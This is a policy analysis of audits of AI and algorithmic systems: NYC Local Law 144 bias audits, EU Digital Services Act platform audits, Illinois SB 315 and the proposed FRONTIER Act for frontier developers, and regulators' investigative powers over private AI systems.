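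Withholding a bad audit can be rational for an employer. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city notices it. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit for much more. Employers may fear federal investigators less now that the federal commission has decided to drop the four-fifths rule, but private plaintiffs can still use the ratio as evidence.

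### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is consistent with the nine out of 386 in the earlier study because an audit can contain many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.80, the chance that at least one does is 46%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group did worse than a White group.

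Missing data makes even these results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and in several audits they outnumbered those who had. Where an audit gave the number of these applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratio for each group by assuming that all of them belonged to it and that the tool had selected none or all of them. On these assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. This test is deliberately extreme, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The law requires auditors to state how many applicants have missing data but not how many of them the tool selected, which would narrow the range.

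Some audits didn't describe the employer's own hiring. The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit even if it contains little or none of that employer's data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's software that appear to contain results from the same analyses. This may be legal, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell from its report how JetBlue uses the software.

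If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, and 16% of the reports used it. The law doesn't require test data to resemble real applicants. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit can't detect bias, because random scores will be about equal for every group whatever the tool does.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law defines the ratio by comparison with the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

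The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit in a public register and keep old versions available. This would at least let the city see when an employer stopped publishing audits.

### The state audits the city

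The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective".

The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results. The count doesn't establish that 17 employers broke the law, because the violations are only potential and one company could account for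 several. But a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference, especially as the department hadn't used its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

The choice of companies was an even bigger weakness. The department took all 32 from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits. It was therefore checking the employers that had done the most to comply, and couldn't find any that used a tool without publishing an audit.

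The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Rejected applicants rarely know whether software made the decision, so the department would probably receive few complaints even if the hotline worked perfectly.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources for more active enforcement. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to look for violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations that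 the Comptroller had found.

Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from such enforcement. DCI also conducted all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicate results. The department's promises should improve how it handles employers that come to its attention, but they do little about employers that have decided the law doesn't apply to them. It is still unclear whether the promises have led to any fines.

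### How the EU's platform audits work

Under the EU's DSA, whether a service must be audited depends on its size (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*), so a company can't avoid an audit by describing its software differently. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each designated service to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give it access to all relevant data.

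The auditor checks whether the service meets each obligation that applies to it. Some obligations are simple, such as having a contact point for authorities, but others are very broad. Article 34 requires a service to assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them.

For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and then gives an overall opinion. The rules call for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company has a month to write an implementation report, which must explain how it will make the changes or justify refusing. It publishes the audit report and the implementation report but may redact sensitive information.

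Deciding what counts as compliance is difficult. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but doesn't specify how often that is. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, usually copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook's threshold for "frequently" began at seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user in the affected country for 24 hours.

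Outsiders benefit from learning these definitions, which companies might otherwise have kept private. But an auditor who accepts them is checking whether Facebook follows its own reading of the law. Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree with one another, as lower courts do. The EU's detailed audit rules are less clear on this point, because they tell auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the company's own benchmarks. Holznagel's view seems right at least for definitions that are hard to defend, because an auditor who says nothing about a weak definition makes it look acceptable.

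### Two rounds of reports

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms covered, so the analysis partly describes its own work.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
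| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions on single obligations | 11% | 6% |

For the first round, Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 overall opinions as negative, while KPMG's percentage implies 16. The difference probably comes from how the two sources classified reports without an overall opinion. In the second round, 19 services received a negative opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

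The overall opinion is a poor measure of how well a company is complying, because a platform that fails one obligation usually gets the same negative opinion as a platform that fails twenty.

The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, but the improvement comes partly from how KPMG counted. The percentages in each round exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor finds a violation one year and declines to judge the same obligation the next, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the company has changed nothing. The second round also included four services that weren't in the first.

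Auditors reached negative conclusions most often on the duties that were easiest to check. In the second round, 43% of services failed the requirement to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it. For the duty to reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections, auditors reached a negative conclusion for only 9% of services and no conclusion for 17%. A missing notification is easy to prove, but an auditor who calls a risk assessment inadequate needs a standard for an adequate one, so the lower failure rate doesn't show that platforms comply better with the duty to reduce risks.

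The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audit reports on a single duty, to let users label their posts as advertising, and found that the reports varied significantly in how they documented compliance. Readers therefore can't assume that two positive conclusions rest on similar evidence.

### Obligations under investigation

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating them. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, on the grounds that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen.

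However, auditors can rarely be sure they have seen all the evidence, and reasonable assurance doesn't require certainty. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for these gaps, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suggests that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The practice leaves the obligations where there is most reason to suspect a violation without an independent opinion.

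FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), reached conclusions even on the obligations that the Commission was investigating. It was the only auditor in that round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. For instance, X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce the assessment. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

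For the second round, X hired BDO, which reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, all the conclusions BDO did reach were positive or positive with comments, although its overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. A change isn't suspicious in itself, and some audit rules require it, but X replaced an auditor that had criticized it with a firm from the group advising restraint. Article 37 doesn't prevent companies from doing this.

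### How auditors tested recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main factors behind these choices and to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In the first round of audits, auditors gave negative conclusions on 13% to 25% of services, depending on the requirement. In the second round they gave none, though KPMG says many services still don't explain well enough how they weight the factors.

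These conclusions concern disclosure and choice more than the system's effects. For YouTube, EY inspected documentation and code and checked that the main factors matched those in YouTube's public explanation. This check can reveal a false explanation, but not whether the system leads teenagers to harmful videos. EY also said it offered no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording in audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

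Auditors could have learned more by using the products. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram users had to keep reselecting the option without profiling. An auditor with a test account could have checked this in a few minutes, but Holznagel notes that EY didn't raise it as a problem.

The EU's rules require auditors to test algorithms when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, and otherwise let them decide whether to test. Holznagel argues that published research, whistleblowers' evidence and the Commission's own investigations should be enough to raise such doubts. His argument is convincing, particularly because the auditors considered those same investigations serious enough to withhold a conclusion.

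Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and set a deadline of the end of December 2026 for meeting the additional obligations. If ChatGPT's auditor also offers no assurance on algorithmic systems, the audit will leave out most of what people would want to know about ChatGPT.

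### What the regulators did next

*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) says that national regulators and the Commission read the first round of reports to identify the most common risks. The Commission, however, bases its enforcement on its own investigations. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. By January 2026, two had ended in binding commitments and one in a €120 million fine, which X received in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The Commission was still investigating how X manages systemic risks.

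Enforcement sped up in 2026. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) puts total fines at €870 million, with 86% of that amount imposed on two Chinese-owned marketplaces, AliExpress and Temu. In the first round of audits, AliExpress's auditor had reached no conclusion on how the company managed systemic risks. Temu hadn't published an audit report by December 2025. In November 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA.

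A third round of reports is now out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of all three rounds. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Compact expected this round to cover more, including a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. Auditors could also measure platforms against the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting children, which are more specific than the DSA. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began a six-week consultation on how the DSA has worked, so the auditors' critics can ask for clearer criteria and for the gaps to be closed.

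### A ratio or an opinion

New York City's law prescribes a calculation, but no result counts as a failure, so the law lacks the criterion for judging the tool that a strict definition of an audit requires. EU law contains a criterion and requires auditors to reach a verdict, but it often doesn't specify how to measure compliance. For the broadest duties, the criterion is so vague that auditors mostly check paperwork.

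Anyone with the same records can recalculate the ratios in a Local Law 144 bias audit, which is how Gerchick and colleagues could show how much the missing applicants mattered. Nobody can check EY's conclusion on YouTube's risk assessment this way, because the report doesn't contain the evidence. But a Local Law 144 audit covers less than a DSA audit can. It leaves out age and disability, whether the tool predicts good work, and what recruiters do with the score, while a DSA audit can in principle cover almost anything a platform does, including how its staff respond to complaints.

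The EU's clearest advantage is its public list of designated services, which let outsiders know that Temu's report was missing. New York has no such list, and a register of audits wouldn't be enough while employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however employers say they use the result. That would require audits of some tools with little influence on hiring, but this seems worthwhile to find out which employers have failed to publish an audit.

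The EU could in turn adopt fixed calculations like New York's for duties that can be measured that way. For example, every auditor could report the share of complaints that a platform answered within 72 hours, however the platform defines "timely". No single figure could show whether a platform has done enough to protect elections, so an auditor would still have to be willing to make that judgment.

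## Laws and pledges on audits of frontier developers

No American law yet requires frontier developers to have an outside auditor check their safety practices. Illinois will require this from 2028 under SB 315, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require it nationally. The bill would also make the largest developers hire a second outside body to judge whether they control their risks well enough. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

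The table compares Illinois's law with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026. Both apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Over $500 million revenue in the past year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spent in three years |
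| What the outsider judges | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | Compliance with the company's own framework | Whether the company reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
| Access | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, in unredacted form |
| Who reads the report | The public and the state, with redactions | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department in full | The Commerce Department in full; the public, with redactions |
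| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence |

Whether a young company needs an audit can depend on the choice of threshold. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not need one under either set of rules, even if it were using a very dangerous model internally.

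### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is similar to California's SB 53 but adds an outside audit. Each year, a large developer must hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks whether the company's safety framework addresses ten required topics, whether the company follows that framework, and whether its reports on new models contain the required information. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk.

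The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law doesn't require it to change auditors after a few years.

Access is also limited. The law entitles the auditor to materials, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but doesn't mention tests of the models or interviews with staff. A developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

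The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section"
- any "material deviations", the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out
- a list of the people who worked on the audit
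- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the method and "the nature of the information reviewed"
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

This is more than many voluntary evaluation reports disclose. But the auditor doesn't have to state a level of assurance or list what the company refused to show. "Substantially complied" also leaves room for judgment. If a developer skipped one of 60 required reviews, two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the deviation was material.

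Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either can then request the report, but the developer has to provide it only "subject to the redactions permitted under subsection (g)". That subsection lets the developer remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A request therefore seems to give the attorney general little or nothing beyond the copy it already has.

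The developer must describe and justify its redactions, as far as the reasons for them allow. It must also keep the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years. Another clause exempts "any unredacted version" from public-records requests, so the law's drafters apparently expected the state to obtain full reports sometimes. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but the evidence needed to justify suing may be in the redacted passage.

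Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making false statements about catastrophic risk and not following the company's own framework. A weak framework isn't a violation if it covers the required topics. The fine for a first skipped audit can't exceed $1 million, which is what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately thorough audit would cost, so bad publicity may deter large companies more than the fine.

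Illinois avoided a gap in New York City's law by requiring large frontier developers to register with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027. The agency will publish a list of them, so outsiders will be able to see which registered companies haven't published an audit.

New York State's RAISE Act probably doesn't require an audit. Reports conflict on this, apparently because an early version of the bill required a yearly third-party audit, and legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53, under which a developer describes how it uses outside assessors but doesn't have to hire any.

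### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The compliance audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows Illinois's, with an almost identical list of report contents. It would improve on Illinois's mainly by letting the auditor question staff and examine systems, and by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those requirements would make it harder for a company to pass by promising very little. The developer would also have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

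For the very largest developers, the bill adds an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. An IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same thresholds for a catastrophe as SB 53.

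Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion a year and it fails. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and the bill doesn't specify how to weigh benefits to some people against risks to others.

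An assessment would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

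If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report this within seven days, which partly solves the problem of audits going out of date. The IVO must also disclose any material limits on its access, and the under secretary can order another assessment to check the IVO's findings. If a federal or participating state official thinks a redaction goes too far, the under secretary has 30 days to review it.

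If an IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce "as soon as practicable", and within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

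The 72 hours begin only when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so a hesitant IVO could take weeks after first seeing worrying evidence. If a report is unfavourable but doesn't find an imminent catastrophe, the developer must respond to recommended corrections. The bill doesn't directly require it to make them, although the under secretary's rules could. A company might therefore receive an unfavourable opinion every six months and keep selling the model.

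### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

IVOs come from the idea of a regulatory market, proposed in 2019 by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In such a market, the government sets the outcomes companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to oversee the companies. Each company has to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. Supporters expect specialised firms to keep up with the technology more easily than a government agency that writes detailed rules and pays civil-service salaries.

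Competition can also favour leniency, because companies have a reason to choose the least demanding regulator. The government therefore has to identify regulators that do poor work and revoke their licences. That is feasible when failures are common, as with polluting factories, but a lenient IVO could oversee a dangerous developer for years without a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary revoke a licence if the models an IVO verified don't achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had recommended adequate corrections and the developer ignored them. To use this power before a disaster, the under secretary would need staff who could assess the models themselves.

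IVOs would also have very few customers, so each would depend heavily on its clients. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, describes the bill's targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and be independent of the AI industry, but the developer would still choose which one to hire.

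The licensing scheme could be difficult to start. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation in the models the applicant would assess. If no applicant can meet that standard, nobody gets a licence and the duty to hire an IVO never begins. If the under secretary interprets it loosely, the first licences may go to organisations with unproven methods.

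The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few organisations would take on work that could bankrupt them. But such broad immunity makes losing their licence the main penalty for carelessness.

As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence if someone sued over injury or damage. Companies would have had a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for an easy certifier. Virginia's HB 797, from 2026, also took up independent verification. California's AB 1405 was more modest, proposing a state register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct. A register helps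 the public identify auditors, but enrolment doesn't prove that they are competent.

### State laws and the fight over the bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same article reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in its statement *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

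The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed the override, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The July bill would still have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could have kept laws on the use of AI, the protection of children and their own purchases of AI. Despite the word "new", the clause could have applied to existing laws, and so could have ended Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted.

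The FRONTIER Act's appeal for developers is a single set of rules. Obernolte argued that the bill would give them "clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophe. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but still wanted improvements. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more reserved.

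Overriding SB 315 would have been a reasonable trade if the federal system worked, since the federal bill's auditors would have had better access and its fines could have been far larger. But the states would have given up their laws before anyone knew whether the under secretary would write strict rules or find a competent IVO. A federal minimum that let states go further would avoid that risk, though it would duplicate some paperwork. Illinois can already reduce the duplication, because its emergency management agency can recognise equivalent federal requirements, including outside audits, and let developers comply with those instead.

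Trahan has since moved in this direction. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that her revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

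There are also two competing proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and would also use independent verification organizations (IVOs). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals but object that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

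Cost is a weak objection to the compliance audit. For the smallest company in the July bill's large tier, three yearly audits at $1 million each would come to 0.3% of the $1 billion it had spent on AI development. They could amount to 6% of its revenue, compared with 0.06% for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Audits are therefore a greater burden for smaller firms, but only for firms that can already raise a billion dollars. The concern that the bill favours large companies was stronger when applied to the override, because a company operating nationwide gains most from replacing several state laws with one federal law.

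### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

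The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

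The accord's main advantage is that these companies should have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But it sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor never produced a report.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. During that month, a company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work. A company could avoid this by having its internal team write the standards and publishing them before the auditor begins.

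## How public authorities examine private AI systems

The six companies in the White House accord will choose their own auditors and negotiate what those auditors see. A regulator doesn't need a company's permission, and legislators decide what it may examine. A company can challenge a regulator's questions in court but can't replace the regulator with a more lenient examiner.

| | Company assessing itself | Auditor the company hires | Regulator with legal powers |
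|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anything staff know or look for | What the contract or an audit law allows | What the law lets it demand, with penalties for refusal |
| Criterion | The company's own rules, or its reading of the law | Agreed with the client, unless a law sets it | Set by legislation |
| After a bad finding | The company decides what to change | The auditor reports it and may lose the client | The regulator can order changes or seek a fine |
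| Who can hold the examiner to account | The company's directors | The client, and an oversight body if there is one | Legislatures and courts |

Meta, X and TikTok went to court over demands from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, for data on their content moderation. Ofcom had to justify its demands to a judge. The companies lost because they failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. If a company refused such data to a hired auditor, the auditor could usually do little more than note the refusal in the report.

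Legislatures provide another check by questioning public authorities, which owe the public answers that an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement does not. For example, when a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, the European Commission replied with staff numbers.

A regulator's legal mandate also limits what it can examine. A privacy commissioner can investigate whether a developer had the right to use people's data, but not whether its chatbot would help someone build a weapon. A hired auditor can examine both if the contract covers them.

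### From complaint to outcome in the ChatGPT case

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, began investigating ChatGPT in 2023 after a complaint that OpenAI was using personal information without consent (Taylor, *Privacy commissioner to release results of investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, 2026). The privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the investigation. Regulators can also start a case because of a news report, a whistleblower's evidence or their own monitoring.

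Regulators next collect information. Canadian law lets the federal commissioner, Dufresne, summon witnesses and demand records, although he described OpenAI as open and responsive, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. According to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, the regulators examined how OpenAI had obtained its training data, which came from public web pages, licensed datasets and users' conversations. They then compared OpenAI's practices with its legal duties. Their 128-page report covers seven issues, including consent, accuracy and how long OpenAI keeps data, according to PPC Land (2026).

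Documents can settle many questions about a private AI system, but when the dispute is about what software does, a regulator has to test the software itself. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum gives the example of Trivago, a hotel comparison site. Australia's competition regulator inspected Trivago's ranking algorithm and found that it favoured hotels that paid the site higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Users could see that the top offer often wasn't the cheapest, but the regulator needed access to Trivago's system to establish why. In 2022 an Australian court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading customers.

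In May 2026, the four Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws when it first developed ChatGPT. Among other things, they found that OpenAI hadn't obtained consent to collect and use personal information, and that people couldn't access, correct or delete it.

A company can normally respond to a regulator's case before the outcome is final. In a Canadian privacy investigation, OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had complied "in most respects", but agreed to take further measures, according to AI Law Wiki's *Canada OpenAI Privacy Investigation 2026*.

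The last step is an order or a settlement. In the Canadian investigation of OpenAI, the regulators made recommendations, and the company had already begun taking steps to improve privacy (OIPC of Alberta, *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026). If OpenAI had refused, the federal commissioner couldn't have ordered it to comply and would have had to go to the Federal Court. The three provincial regulators can issue orders. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release, Dufresne called for Canada to modernise its privacy laws.

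The delay was a more serious problem than the lack of a federal order, because the findings concern early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had replaced in ChatGPT long before the report appeared. The report is still useful as guidance, because developers continue to train models on web pages that contain personal information.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. These developers have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts its powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. An investigation can escalate as follows:

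1. The AI Office talks to the developer. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these "technical compliance dialogues" are the first tool of choice.
2. The Commission requests documents or other information under Article 91 of the Act. It must state the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline.
3. If the information is insufficient, or there is a possible systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It first consults a board of national representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work.
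4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers safeguards of its own, the Commission can make them binding.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

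Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing to provide information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to those offences too.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the European Commission ask, during an evaluation, for source code, model weights and any access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which would prevent the developer from learning what the evaluators tested. METR's embedded team at Anthropic also has employee-like access, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

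Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. The developer can object to the expert but doesn't choose them, which removes the main source of pressure on a hired auditor.

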